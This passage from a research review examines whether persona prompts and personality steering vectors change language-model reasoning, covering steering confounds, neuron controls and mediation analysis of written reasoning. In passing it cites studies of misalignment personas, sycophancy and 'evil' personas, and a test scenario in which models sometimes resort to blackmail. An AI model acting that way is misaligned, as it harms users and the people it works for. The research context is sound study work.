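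The main test used NormBank, a collection of situations in which a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected. The vectors were built with A meaning taboo, B normal and C expected, so a vector towards "expected" could favour either that meaning or just the letter C. If the test instead makes A "expected" and C "normal", the vector would favour A if it tracks the meaning and C if it tracks the letter. The table gives averages over four models and three pairs of meanings, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of equal length. An increase of 1 multiplies the odds of the favoured answer over the alternative by about 2.7.

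| Meanings of A / B / C in the test | Push towards the original letter | Push towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (unchanged) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |

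The push towards the original letter stayed strong under every reassignment, but the push towards the meaning mostly vanished or reversed. A researcher who used only the first row would have concluded that the vectors controlled the model's judgement of social norms.

The effect could also come from an option's row rather than its letter, since A normally comes first. To separate the two, Gao and colleagues varied the order of the rows and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. In all four models, the effect depended more on the label's place in its sequence (last for C, Z and 3) than on its row, though it was weaker with the new labels. In Qwen2.5 7B, the effect depended more on the option's meaning than on its label in this larger test.

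The preference for letters arose because the researchers recorded the activations just before the answer, when the model had already read the options and the instruction to choose one. When they used vectors from the end of the scenario, before any letters appeared, the letter effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004 on a probability scale.

Gao and colleagues then looked for the part of the vector responsible. For many prompts, they calculated which small change in the activations would most increase one letter's score relative to another's. A handful of directions, at most 16, captured most of these changes. They split each vector into a part within those directions and a remainder:

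v = v_letters + v_rest, with |v|² = |v_letters|² + |v_rest|²

The first part had 15.4% of the squared length but kept 96.3% of the letter effect, while the rest kept 1.0%. Removing the first part didn't reveal an effect on meaning.

This also shows why matching by length is a weak control. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions has on average less than half a percent of its squared length in any given 16 of them. The learned vector had 15.4%, so the two would affect the answer letters very differently even at the same length.

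On one task, Social Chemistry 101, where the model judges actions to be bad, ok or good, the vectors pushed more towards the intended meaning than towards the original letter under all five reassignments. This may be because of the layers steered rather than the task. Gao and colleagues steered at middle layers on this task but about three-quarters of the way through the model on NormBank. When they steered at the halfway point on NormBank, the push towards the meaning was larger there too. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, they steered at the later layers and the push towards the letter was larger overall, with Qwen again the exception.

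Personality vectors are probably less prone to this problem, since researchers usually build them from free replies and apply them near the middle of the model. The risk is higher for vectors built from yes-or-no questionnaires. NPTI finds its neurons in free replies but changes them in every layer, including the late ones, where a change can easily affect which answer letter the model picks. A researcher could easily check for this on MMLU-Pro and GPQA by keeping the steering fixed, reordering the options and seeing whether the same answers still become more likely. GSM8K avoids this confound because its answers aren't letters.

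### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that a steering vector can contain parts with no effect on behaviour. To test this, they added random perpendicular vectors of length one to the vectors for five traits, including agreeableness. Classifiers rated the outputs almost the same, with an average difference of about 0.12 standard deviations. This is weak support if the trait vectors are much longer than one, since the addition would then barely change them. The argument also holds only approximately, for weak steering, and it requires the added component to have no effect on any prompt, not just those in the experiment.

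If two vectors produce identical output on every prompt, they also produce the same GSM8K score, so for test scores it doesn't matter which one actually represents the trait. But two vectors that match only on the trait test could make a model sound equally introverted in conversation while one of them disrupts arithmetic. The openness results in *DPN-LE* look like a case of this, with nearly equal trait scores but maths losses of 66 and 5 points.

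Researchers can induce a trait by several methods, just as they can word a persona prompt in several ways. For example, they can induce introversion with NPTI, with a smaller set of neurons and with a steering vector derived from different texts, adjust all three until the trait is equally strong, and then compare the scores. A drop in score under only one method comes from that method, but a drop under all three could still come from something they share, such as a stereotype in the replies that all three started from.

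### Random neurons as a control for trait neurons

For low extraversion, the random-neuron control missing from the study by Chen and colleagues could go like this:

1. Count the neurons that NPTI raises and the neurons that it caps in each layer.
2. Pair each of them with a random neuron from the same layer that NPTI didn't select. The partner should have a similar range of activations and be above zero about as often.
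3. Raise the partners of the raised neurons by the same amounts, and cap the partners of the capped ones at zero.
4. Measure the disruption on unrelated prompts, and adjust the strength of the random set until it matches.
5. Run the benchmark, then repeat with new random partners.

Matching only the number of neurons would not be enough, because neurons differ in how often they are active and how strongly their weights connect them to the rest of the model. Capping a neuron that is rarely above zero changes almost nothing, so a control with too many such neurons would be too gentle. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a set of "keystone" neurons whose removal makes a model collapse. Removing the same number of random neurons from the same kind of component did limited damage, and removing those with the largest weights lowered performance without causing a collapse. Matching the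 disruption in step 4 should compensate for some of these differences.

One random set isn't enough either. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compares neurons that carry particular concepts with random sets of the same size. A few of the random sets included neurons that the model depends on heavily, and the spread of the results kept growing as more sets were drawn. The smallest possible p-value with B random sets is 1/(B + 1), so with twenty sets it can't go below 4.8%. To test all ten poles at an overall level of 5% with a simple correction for multiple tests, a researcher would need at least 199 sets. Running that many would take a lot of compute on all 6,511 BBH puzzles but would be manageable on a few hundred.

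Unlike random neurons, the neurons NPTI picks respond together to some difference between texts. A stricter control would run the whole procedure on a difference unrelated to personality, such as replies about food versus replies about travel. If the "food neurons" lowered maths scores as much as the introversion neurons did, the drop would come from changing any coordinated set of neurons this strongly.

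Controls like these have given clear results for other parts of a persona. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that removing one direction cut a model's rate of misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%, while removing random directions with a similar effect on coherence left it near 22%. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), switching off a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, sharply reduced how strongly a model expressed a persona from its prompt. Switching off random heads did not, and the model's MMLU score stayed about the same with the persona heads off.

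The neuron control would show how much of the 39.5-point fall in BBH under low extraversion came from the disturbance. If changing matched random neurons lowered the score by 35 points, introversion could account for at most a few points. If it lowered the score by only 3, the loss would depend on the neurons chosen for extraversion, and further tests would need to establish whether changing them had affected the model's reasoning or the way it wrote its answers.

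## How a persona prompt acts inside the model

Chen and colleagues chose steering to intervene on a model's internal representations, but a persona prompt changes those too. The prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so it can affect an answer only through the activations the model computes while producing it. Prompting and steering must therefore differ in which activations they change, on which tokens and by how much.

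### The prompt's effect, token by token

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured a persona prompt as if it were a form of steering. They had a model answer a question under a persona instruction and saved the reply. Then they ran the model over that same reply twice, once after the instruction and the question and once after the question alone, and subtracted the activations:

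Δᵢ = hᵢ(with the persona prompt) − hᵢ(without it)

Here hᵢ is the list of activations at a chosen layer for token i of the reply. Adding Δᵢ to the unprompted activations gives exactly the prompted ones. In this sense a prompt is a steering method that adds a different vector at each token, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token.

When Llama 3.2 3B was given a prompt for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), Δᵢ was large on some tokens and close to zero on others. It was largest on sentence markers and at points where a sycophantic reply could diverge from an ordinary one. Heyman and Vandeputte saw similar unevenness with other traits and models. This makes sense because the reply's tokens get information from the persona line only through attention, which weights earlier tokens differently for each new token.

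The subtraction leaves out part of the persona's effect. Once a reply has opened with flattery, both runs process that text, so Δᵢ measures only what the prompt adds to its effect. A small Δᵢ halfway through a reply could mean that the persona has no influence there, or that the text already written is enough to sustain the persona without the prompt.

If maths replies show the same unevenness, a line assigning an introverted persona may barely change the activations in the middle of an equation, while a steering vector changes them as much there as anywhere else. NPTI could also change them there, because its effect on the residual stream varies from token to token but not according to where a persona would matter. The measurements come from conversation, so someone would have to repeat the subtraction on GSM8K replies to find out whether maths replies are uneven too.

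### When a prompt and a vector would coincide

Heyman and Vandeputte set out two assumptions under which a persona prompt would amount to ordinary steering:

- One direction: at every token, the prompt's effect is a multiple of the same vector, so Δᵢ = cᵢv.
- Equal strength: the length of Δᵢ is the same at every token.

If both hold, and cᵢ never changes sign, then Δᵢ = αv, which is the usual steering formula. The uneven effects described above contradict the condition of equal strength.

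To find out how much this matters, Heyman and Vandeputte trained steering methods to imitate the prompt. One kept the strength constant. Another computed a strength for each token from the activations at that token:

cᵢ = α · max(0, hᵢ · w + b)

where training sets w and b. They tested these on personas for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Stronger steering usually makes replies less coherent, so the table compares trait scores out of 100 at the point where steered replies were as coherent as those from the persona prompt. The standard vector is the difference between two averages, as in most personality steering.

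| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Standard vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained, constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained, strength varies by token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained, constant strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained, strength varies by token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

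When the text was equally coherent, the traits came through less than half as strongly with the standard vector as with the prompt. Making the persona equally strong with the vector therefore makes the text less coherent, which is a problem for measuring capability.

When the researchers steered one layer, varying the strength by token added between 9 and 25 points. Steering every layer helped more, and varying the strength then added little. So steering at a constant strength is a poor description of what a prompt does, but it can still produce much the same behaviour.

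The later layers seem to be part of the reason. Heyman and Vandeputte measured each method's error, the distance between its activations and the prompted ones, on a scale where no steering scores 1. Steering a single layer raised the error above 1 at that layer, so the activations there were further from the prompted ones than with no steering. In later layers, the error fell below 1 and the pattern across tokens began to resemble the prompt's. The model had partly redistributed the effect of steering to the tokens that a prompt would have affected.

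The best imitation of the prompt was applied in all layers, with varying strength. From layer 10 onwards, its activations were closer to the prompt's than those of differently worded instructions for the same trait were to one another. By this measure, rewording a persona prompt can change the activations more than replacing it with a good imitation does.

The one-direction assumption doesn't always hold either. When Heyman and Vandeputte tried to imitate formatting instructions from IFEval, training barely reduced the error for several kinds of instruction, which suggests that those need more than one direction. Persona prompts may sometimes have the same problem. For example, a teacher persona that writes out numbered steps has both a manner and a format, and a single vector might capture only one of them.

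### A shift in the odds of a trait

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, compare the methods by their effect on behaviour. They treat a persona as a latent concept, something that the model infers from the text and that then shapes its answers. The model's "belief" in the concept is the probability of an answer that fits it. In their account, examples in the prompt supply evidence for the concept, while steering changes its prior, the probability before any evidence. In Bayesian statistics these contributions add up once they are in the form of log-odds:

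log( P / (1 − P) ) = b + aα + cNᵏ

P is the probability of an answer that fits the persona, b is the model's starting point, α is the steering strength and N is the number of examples in the prompt. The constants a and c set how much steering and examples count. The exponent k is below 1 because each further example adds less than the one before.

Suppose b = −4, c = 1 and k = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 16 examples to reach even odds, since −4 + √16 = 0. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces this to 4 examples, while steering that subtracts 2 increases it to 36.

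Bigelow and colleagues tested this with five personas, including a narcissist and a moral nihilist. They showed Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of a persona saying whether it would make a given statement, then asked about a new statement. The answer that fitted the persona was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a vector that only favoured "yes" would not have improved the match to the persona. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. It also predicted how many examples the model would need before it adopted the persona, with a correlation of 0.97.

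This is good evidence that the effects of steering and examples add as the formula describes, at least for moderate steering strengths. It's weaker evidence for the Bayesian interpretation, because the sum is the same whether one calls the steering term a prior or extra evidence, and four fitted constants can match many smooth S-shaped curves. When the researchers steered too strongly, the pattern no longer held, and in Phi-4-mini steering had no clear effect.

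They also used examples rather than role instructions. An instruction such as "You are an introverted person" might work like many examples, but that would need its own test. The formula also covers only answers that express the persona, so a prompt and a vector could raise the log-odds of those answers by the same amount and still have very different side effects on arithmetic.

### From the persona's words to the answer

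In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) traced how a persona's effect passes through a model. They prompted Llama 3.2 1B with 16 identities that differed by one adjective, such as "good student", "bad student" and "Asian student", and compared its answers on MMLU. For ten pairs of identities, they picked questions that the model got right under one identity and wrong under the other.

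They then used activation patching, which here meant copying one component's output from the run with the right answer into the run with the wrong one. They measured how much this raised the correct letter's score relative to the average of all four letters. If copying a component's output shifts the answer toward the correct letter, that component carries some of the difference between the identities.

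The largest effects came from patching the feed-forward networks in layers 1 to 3 and the attention in layers 9 to 11. In the first feed-forward layer, patching only the token that named the identity had almost the same effect as patching every token. These early layers had no direct effect on the output, so they must have acted through later ones. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early layers turn the adjective into a richer representation of the persona and that the middle attention layers use it to shape the answer. In line with this, several attention heads that focused on racial identities attended to them much less after the researchers patched the early layers.

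Part of this result follows from the design of any such model, because the prompts differed at the identity and only attention can carry information from there to the token where the model answers. The new findings are how early the model processes the identity's meaning and where attention picks it up. Swapping "good" and "sharp", which have similar meanings, had a noticeably smaller effect than most other swaps, which supports the claim that meaning matters.

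However, the effects on performance were tiny. The gap between positive and negative identities in the probability of the correct answer averaged 0.27 percentage points. Where the model's answer changed from right to wrong, its top choices were probably almost tied, so almost any change of wording might have changed the answer. The model also had to answer immediately with a letter, so the experiment provides little evidence about step-by-step reasoning.

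Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, examined how a persona combines with a task. He compared activations from four prompts: a neutral one, one with only the persona, one with only the task and one with both. If the persona changes the activations by Δ_X, the task changes them by Δ_Y and both together change them by Δ_XY, then simple addition would mean

Δ_XY ≈ Δ_X + Δ_Y

This held fairly well around the start of the answer. In a test of eight long personas and six tasks on Gemma 2 2B, the change from persona and task together had a median cosine of 0.82 with the sum of their separate changes, measured halfway through the model at the last token of the prompt. The separate changes had a cosine of only 0.17 with each other, so their directions were largely distinct. Replacing the real activations with the sum in the early layers hardly altered the model's predictions for the next ten tokens, but the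 approximation got worse in later layers.

Xu's second measurement casts doubt on what that result suggests, that one could use steering to add a persona to a task without disturbing the task. He counted replies that contained words typical of the persona, such as "reliability" for an engineer. With the full prompt, 16 of 24 replies contained such a word, and with the sum in place of the real activations, 14 did. When he subtracted the persona's change instead, 15 still did, against only 1 when he deleted the persona text. Changing the activations at that one token evidently had little influence on the persona, so the 14 replies can't show that the sum had carried it.

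Xu attributes this to attention, which lets each new token draw on the persona text again. His last experiment is consistent with this. He replaced the persona text with "a thoughtful person" and inserted the stored sum at the last token of the prompt. The median divergence from the original predictions fell only from 3.05 to 2.84, and even inserting the real activations from the full prompt lowered it only to 2.64. Inserting the sum at several layers didn't help either. A persona prompt seems to act throughout the reply, and a single change at the start can't replace it. Ordinary steering avoids this limitation because it intervenes on every token.

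### Three heads for style

*Steering at the Source* traces a persona's effect to individual attention heads. The researchers looked for the layer where the direction of a persona vector changed abruptly and then stayed stable, which was layer 20 in Qwen2.5 7B and layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B. Within that layer, the same three heads, which they call style modulation heads, contributed most to all six personas they tried, from "humorous" to "evil".

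The experiments on these heads provide the most direct evidence that prompts and steering vectors can produce a persona through some of the same components. Switching off the leading heads in layer 20 and two other layers weakened a persona set by the prompt, and steering the heads in layer 20 produced one when the prompt was neutral.

Steering only these heads also did less damage. Among the five places the researchers steered, these heads gave the best balance between trait expression and coherence in 11 of 12 comparisons on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama.

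They conclude that the heads govern style and have little effect on factual content, because switching them off left MMLU scores and coherence stable. The MMLU result is weak support for this. In the same study, steering the residual stream changed MMLU by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths that made the model's text incoherent. A test that misses such damage could also miss a loss of reasoning ability. Coherence is a better check, but a coherent solution can still contain a wrong step.

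The separation between style and content also has exceptions. Steering the heads towards harmful personas sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores more than steering the residual stream did. In two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B, similar heads were spread over several layers.

One could try to explain a drop in maths scores under an introverted persona prompt by keeping the prompt and switching these heads off. If the model stopped sounding introverted but its score stayed low, something other than the style these heads control would have to be causing the drop. If the score recovered, the result would be ambiguous, because switching off the heads might have removed the whole persona, including any effect it had on reasoning.

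### When a prompt and a vector disagree

If prompts and vectors share components, each should be able to strengthen or weaken the other's effect. Frising and Balcells found that steering no longer affected which statements the model chose about itself when the prompt described an extravert. They suggest that natural-language instructions take precedence over changes to activations.

Their set-up favoured the prompt, though. They added the vector in every layer but only at the last token of the input, while the model could attend to the description at every token it wrote. Given Xu's results, one would expect the description to outperform the vector.

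The vector may also have had an effect that didn't show up in the model's choices. Suppose that steering lowers the log-odds of an extraverted choice by 3. That would reduce a probability of 50% to about 5%. But if the description has already raised the log-odds to 8, the same steering lowers them to 5, and the probability stays above 99%. The model makes the same choices, so steering appears to do nothing. Recording the probabilities of the statements as well as the choices would show whether the prompt cancels the vector's effect or the vector still shifts the probabilities, but too little to change the choices.

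Prompts and vectors can also reinforce each other. Gemma 2 9B followed IFEval's formatting instructions 85.7% of the time with a prompt alone, and 91.5% of the time when Heyman and Vandeputte also added a constant vector at one layer. The vector alone raised compliance only from 11.4% to 13.4%. In Mistral 7B, using a vector alongside the prompt raised compliance from 61.8% to 77.6%, but the replies became somewhat less coherent.

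Persona prompts and activation steering may agree on one measure but not on others. In *Persona Non Grata*, safety test results for the same models differed depending on whether the personas came from prompts or from activation steering.

### What steering controls better

Persona prompts and steering both change activations, and the style modulation heads respond to both, so the evidence above doesn't support treating steering as a deeper intervention than prompting. The reason to use steering is that it gives the researcher more control over which layers and tokens change and how strongly. With a persona prompt, the model's attention determines most of this.

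The drawback of that control is that steering can impose a pattern of activations that no text would produce, whereas a persona prompt changes activations through the model's usual processing of text. A fall in score under steering may therefore be weak evidence about the persona prompts people use, even if the steered model sounds just like the prompted one.

A researcher could use Heyman and Vandeputte's imitation method to connect prompting with steering. They could train the imitation on replies to an introverted persona prompt, then run GSM8K under four conditions: no persona, the prompt, the imitation without the prompt, and a standard steering vector set to express introversion equally strongly. If the prompt and the imitation lowered the score by 3 points and the standard vector lowered it by 15, most of the larger loss would come from how the vector induces introversion. If all three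 lowered it by about the same amount, the unnatural pattern of standard steering would be an unlikely cause, and the next step would be to read the model's worked solutions.

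## How to separate style from reasoning when the model reasons in writing

A model's worked solution can show where an answer went wrong, but not always whether style or reasoning caused the error. When a model reasons step by step, each new token depends on the text it has already written. If a curt persona makes the model skip a line of working, the style has changed, but the model has also lost a result that the next step needed. This problem affects persona prompts and steering equally, because both change what the model writes.

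Deng and colleagues found that steering changed both how their models wrote and how well they scored. Under high conscientiousness, the models explained more and scored slightly better, while under high neuroticism they sounded anxious and scored worse. The researchers didn't test whether the explanations caused the changes in score. Steering may have impaired the models' problem-solving and changed their tone separately. An explanation can also affect an answer only if the model writes it first, and the paper doesn't report the order. The gain on GSM8K under high conscientiousness was only about four questions, so there is little to explain in that case.

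### Total, direct and indirect effects

The total effect of a persona is the whole change in score. The indirect effect is the part that comes from changes in the written reasoning. The rest is the direct effect, which can occur, for example, when the persona changes how the model turns finished reasoning into an answer.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) credits the idea of a natural direct effect to Robins and Greenland and its formal definition to Pearl. To measure this effect, one changes the cause but keeps everything between the cause and the outcome as it was without the change. Here, that means turning the persona on while keeping the reasoning the model wrote without it.

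Because the reasoning is text, researchers can do this by swapping it between conditions. Let S(r, a) be the score when the model writes its reasoning in condition r and its answer in condition a, where 1 means with the persona and 0 means without it. Suppose the scores are:

| Reasoning | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | No persona | 70 |
| Persona | Persona | 60 |
| Persona | No persona | 62 |
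| No persona | Persona | 69 |

The total effect then splits into three parts:

- total: S(1, 1) − S(0, 0) = 60 − 70 = −10
- text alone: S(1, 0) − S(0, 0) = 62 − 70 = −8
- answer alone: S(0, 1) − S(0, 0) = 69 − 70 = −1
- interaction: S(1, 1) − S(1, 0) − S(0, 1) + S(0, 0) = 60 − 62 − 69 + 70 = −1

Eight of the ten lost points come from the written reasoning, because the unmodified model also loses them when it answers from the persona's reasoning. One point comes from the answering step, perhaps because the persona sometimes doesn't commit to a sound solution. The last point is lost only when the persona writes both the reasoning and the answer. For instance, an anxious model might write a correct but hesitant solution and then abandon it, whereas the unmodified model would accept that solution.

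Papers can divide the same scores differently. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* and *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) both define the mediated effect as the total effect minus the direct effect. The mediated effect is then 9 points instead of 8, because it includes the interaction. Publishing all four scores avoids the ambiguity.

The swap also has to remove the persona completely. With a persona prompt, the researcher deletes the persona line and presents the stored reasoning as the start of the model's own reply. With steering, the researcher has the unsteered model process the stored text again from the beginning. If steering is only switched off just before the answer, attention still carries over the effects of steering, because the software normally keeps the activations it computed for earlier tokens.

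Detecting the smaller effects takes a lot of data. On a test of 1,000 questions, a one-point difference is only 10 questions, which could be noise if the swap corrects some answers and spoils others. The interaction is even noisier because it combines four scores.

### How much of an answer travels with the text

The closest experiment to this swap used hints instead of personas. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, inserted the first sentence of that reasoning, then the first two, and so on, and had the model complete the response 100 times from each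 point.

As the researchers inserted more of the text, the model gave the hinted answer more often, although the hint was not in its prompt. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. The hint also made the model write "Wait" 30% less often, so it seems to have made the model reconsider less. A persona could likewise affect reasoning through many slightly worse choices rather than one obvious mistake. But because the researchers selected reasoning that had reached the hinted answer, the experiment doesn't show how often text carries this kind of influence.

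Swapping reasoning between languages gives a similar result. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), maths scores fell when the researchers inserted reasoning written in a language with little training data into a prompt in a widely used language. The opposite swap could raise scores.

Experiments that swap reasoning between models show a weakness in this design, because the model receiving the reasoning can copy the answer stated in it. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning from three stronger models to four weaker ones. On problems from AIME, a maths competition with whole-number answers, the weaker models solved 16% to 46% without help. With a stronger model's complete reasoning, they came within 0.2 points of that model's accuracy on average. Much of this improvement came from copying. When the weaker models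 had to answer immediately from part of the reasoning, 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the point where the text stated the answer.

The same thing would happen in a persona swap. If the stored reasoning ends with "so the total is 42", the model will usually answer 42 with or without the persona. The direct effect will look small, and we can conclude from the 8 points only that the persona's reasoning ends in a wrong number more often.

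One solution is to cut off the reasoning before the answer appears and let the unmodified model finish. When Cheng and colleagues had weaker models do this, 88% of their first correct answers on AIME came before the answer appeared in the text. On MMLU-Pro, many correct answers came early even without further reasoning, because the weaker models could use their own knowledge. The method is therefore most informative on problems the model can't answer without working them out.

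The model that finishes the reasoning may also correct mistakes in the part it was given. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took the first 30% of a small model's reasoning and disturbed it. The small model then solved 65% of the problems in most of its attempts, while a much larger model that continued from the same text solved 97%. So if the unmodified model recovers all 10 points after reading half of the persona's reasoning, that half may have been sound, or it may have contained mistakes that are easy to fix.

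A researcher could distinguish these cases by measuring how likely the model is to reach the right answer when it continues from each point in its text. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) did this for competition maths and found that the likelihood often falls during tangents and jumps at particular insights. Comparing these measurements with and without the persona would show whether the persona lowers accuracy at one bad step or gradually.

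### Rewriting the reasoning in a neutral style

Points that travel with the text could come from its steps or from its wording. To separate these, another model can rewrite the persona's reasoning neutrally, keeping every step, number and mistake. The unmodified model then answers from the rewritten version. In the example, it scored 62 from the original text, so the possible outcomes are:

| Score after rewriting | Likely meaning |
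|---|---|
| About 70 | The steps were good enough, and the wording had caused the loss |
| Between 62 and 70 | Both the wording and the steps had contributed |
| About 62 | The steps were wrong or incomplete |
| Below 62 | The rewriting did damage of its own |

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) includes a suitable instruction for the rewriting model. The model is told to replace self-talk with plain statements that don't use "I" or "let's", and to change nothing else.

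Von Recum and colleagues found that rewriting a model's reasoning can lower its accuracy even when the content stays the same. They started from problems that all nine of their models could solve, had another model rewrite the early part of each model's reasoning, and let the original model continue. They checked by hand that 100 of the rewrites preserved the content. The models still solved most problems, but rewriting reduced accuracy more consistently than inserting false facts or irrelevant Wikipedia passages did.

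This is probably because the rewriting removed expressions of doubt. About 15% of sentences in ordinary reasoning expressed doubt, compared with 7% in the rewritten text and 8% in what the models wrote next. Seven of the nine models also wrote 22% to 62% less reasoning afterwards, but the other two wrote far more.

The ordinary reasoning therefore needs rewriting as well. Suppose this lowers its score from 70 to 67, while the persona's score stays at 62 after its reasoning is rewritten. The gap between the two shrinks from 8 points to 5, so the wording accounts for about 3 points and the steps for about 5. Rewriting only the persona's reasoning would suggest that the wording made no difference, because that score did not change.

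The rewriting model might also correct a mistake in the reasoning. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried two ways to check that a short and a long version of a solution contained the same reasoning: a program that examined the calculations and how they depended on each other, and a language model acting as judge. The program tended to reject long versions and the judge tended to accept them, and the estimated benefit of length was three to four times larger with the program. Using both would be safer, since it would show whether the conclusion depends on the choice of check.

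Rewritten text also differs from what the model would have written. Wang and Reid checked 335 long rewrites and found that the model would not have generated the first token of any of them. Macar and colleagues found that using such text can hide real effects. In a scenario where models sometimes resort to blackmail, inserting sentences written by hand or by other models barely changed the model's decision on average. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced itself at that point had much larger effects. If rewriting the reasoning in a neutral style makes no difference, the model may have ignored the rewritten text.

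### Does longer reasoning help?

Wang and Reid also compared short and long solutions without rewriting them. They sampled each of 25 models repeatedly on the same question and paired a short solution with a longer one that followed the same plan. For most models trained to reason, the longer solutions were no more accurate on MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems. Where longer solutions were more accurate, the extra text tended to contain checks, while restating and elaborating made no difference.

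Models without such training did benefit on GSM8K, where Mistral 7B was 7.9 points more accurate when it wrote the longer version. Most of the personality experiments used GSM8K and models of this kind, so a persona that lengthens or shortens the working could change a score by several points without changing the plan. That fits what Deng and colleagues saw under conscientiousness, where explanations were detailed, although the gain was very small.

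Researchers could pair solutions with and without a persona in the same way. If the solutions with the persona were less accurate even when they followed the same plan, a worse choice of plan couldn't be the reason. The comparison would leave out any question on which the model's plans with the persona never matched its plans without it, and the persona may do the most harm on those questions.

### When doubt is part of the reasoning

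Neuroticism is the hardest trait to analyse this way, because doubt can be useful. In von Recum and colleagues' experiment, models expressed more doubt just after a disturbance, and slightly more when they later reached the right answer. Adding "Wait" after the rewritten text raised the share of logic problems the models solved by up to 3 percentage points. An anxious persona might therefore do better if its anxiety led it to check its work, but worrying without checking would only add words.

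A correlation between doubt and errors doesn't show that doubt causes errors. Herrmann and colleagues tracked activation directions for eight roles, including a "monitor" that watches for confusion. In one model, a strong monitor signal at the end of the reasoning was the best predictor of a wrong answer. But hard questions could cause both the signal and the error, and random directions predicted correctness about as well as the eight role directions did. Correlations between length and errors have the same problem, because models write more when they struggle. Wang and Reid found that longer solutions were less accurate overall, but not when they compared solutions with the same plan.

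A sentence such as "Let me check that again" is part of both the style and the reasoning, so no rewrite can remove one and keep the other. It would be more informative to test two rewrites, one that deletes only the worry ("I'm probably getting this wrong") and keeps every check, and one that deletes the checks too. If only the second changes the score, the change comes from removing the checks rather than the tone.

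Style can also affect which steps the model takes later. Suppose a persona's hesitant opening leads the model to choose a simpler and worse method. Rewriting the style of the finished solution would leave the method unchanged, so the loss in performance would look like a failure of reasoning. To detect this, the researcher could rewrite only the opening and let the model continue from there with the persona still active. If the model then chose the better method, the style of the opening had caused the loss.

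### What it would mean to change a capability

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose roughly that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task when it "tried". It isn't obvious what trying means for a language model, but the condition rightly excludes cases where a model declines a maths problem because its character is shy, or gives a wrong answer because its character is bad at maths. In these cases the model isn't trying to solve the problem in the relevant sense, so its low score is little evidence of whether it could.

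On this view, a persona prompt can't take away a capability, since deleting the prompt restores it. At most, the model can't use the capability while it follows the prompt. Steering is less clear-cut. It leaves the weights unchanged, but one could treat the steered model as a different system and ask what it can do under its own best conditions. If worked examples and plenty of room to reason bring its score back to 70, the steering had made the capability harder to use. If nothing restores the score, it's reasonable to say that the steered system lacks the capability.

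The same distinction applies to gains. Eliciting an ability means getting the model to use what it already has. For instance, Ji and colleagues describe a model that refused to write a medical case study until the prompt gave it the role of a medical researcher. Adding an ability requires a new source of competence, such as further training or information in the prompt. The weaker models that Cheng and colleagues tested solved far more AIME problems when given a stronger model's reasoning, but they were mostly repeating the stronger model's answers, so the gain was not evidence about their own mathematical ability.

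We can test whether a persona elicits an ability the model already has or supplies part of the solution. If it elicits the ability, other prompts should often do so too, and the unmodified model should occasionally succeed over many attempts. Even rare successes count as evidence on problems where guessing is unlikely to work. If the model never succeeds without the persona, the persona text may contain part of the solution, or nobody may have found the right neutral prompt. Failure to elicit an ability is therefore weaker evidence than success.

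### The baseline is a persona too

All of these comparisons use the model without a persona prompt or steering as the baseline, but that model already has a character, because developers train chat models to act as a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied where this character lies among the others a model can play. They gave three open-weight models 275 roles, such as "consultant" and "ghost", and averaged each model's activations over its replies in each role and in the default character. They then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most.

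In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default assistant character was only 3% of the way in from the reviewer and consultant end, but it was nearer the middle on the other main directions. When the researchers repeated the analysis with traits instead of roles, "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" were at the assistant's end, and "flippant" and "bitter" were at the other.

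The baseline is a trained assistant with its own persona, so a persona's effect on a score is the difference between two personas. If an introverted persona scores 5 points below the baseline, it has done worse than that assistant, not worse than a model with no personality. The baseline also isn't neutral between the two poles of a trait. An assistant that is already calm and methodical has to change less to become conscientious than to become careless.

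The default also varies between models. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, Gemma's was closest to traits such as calm and methodical, while Llama's was closer to patient, diplomatic and supportive. Following the line "You are an agreeable person" may therefore require a larger change in one model than in another.

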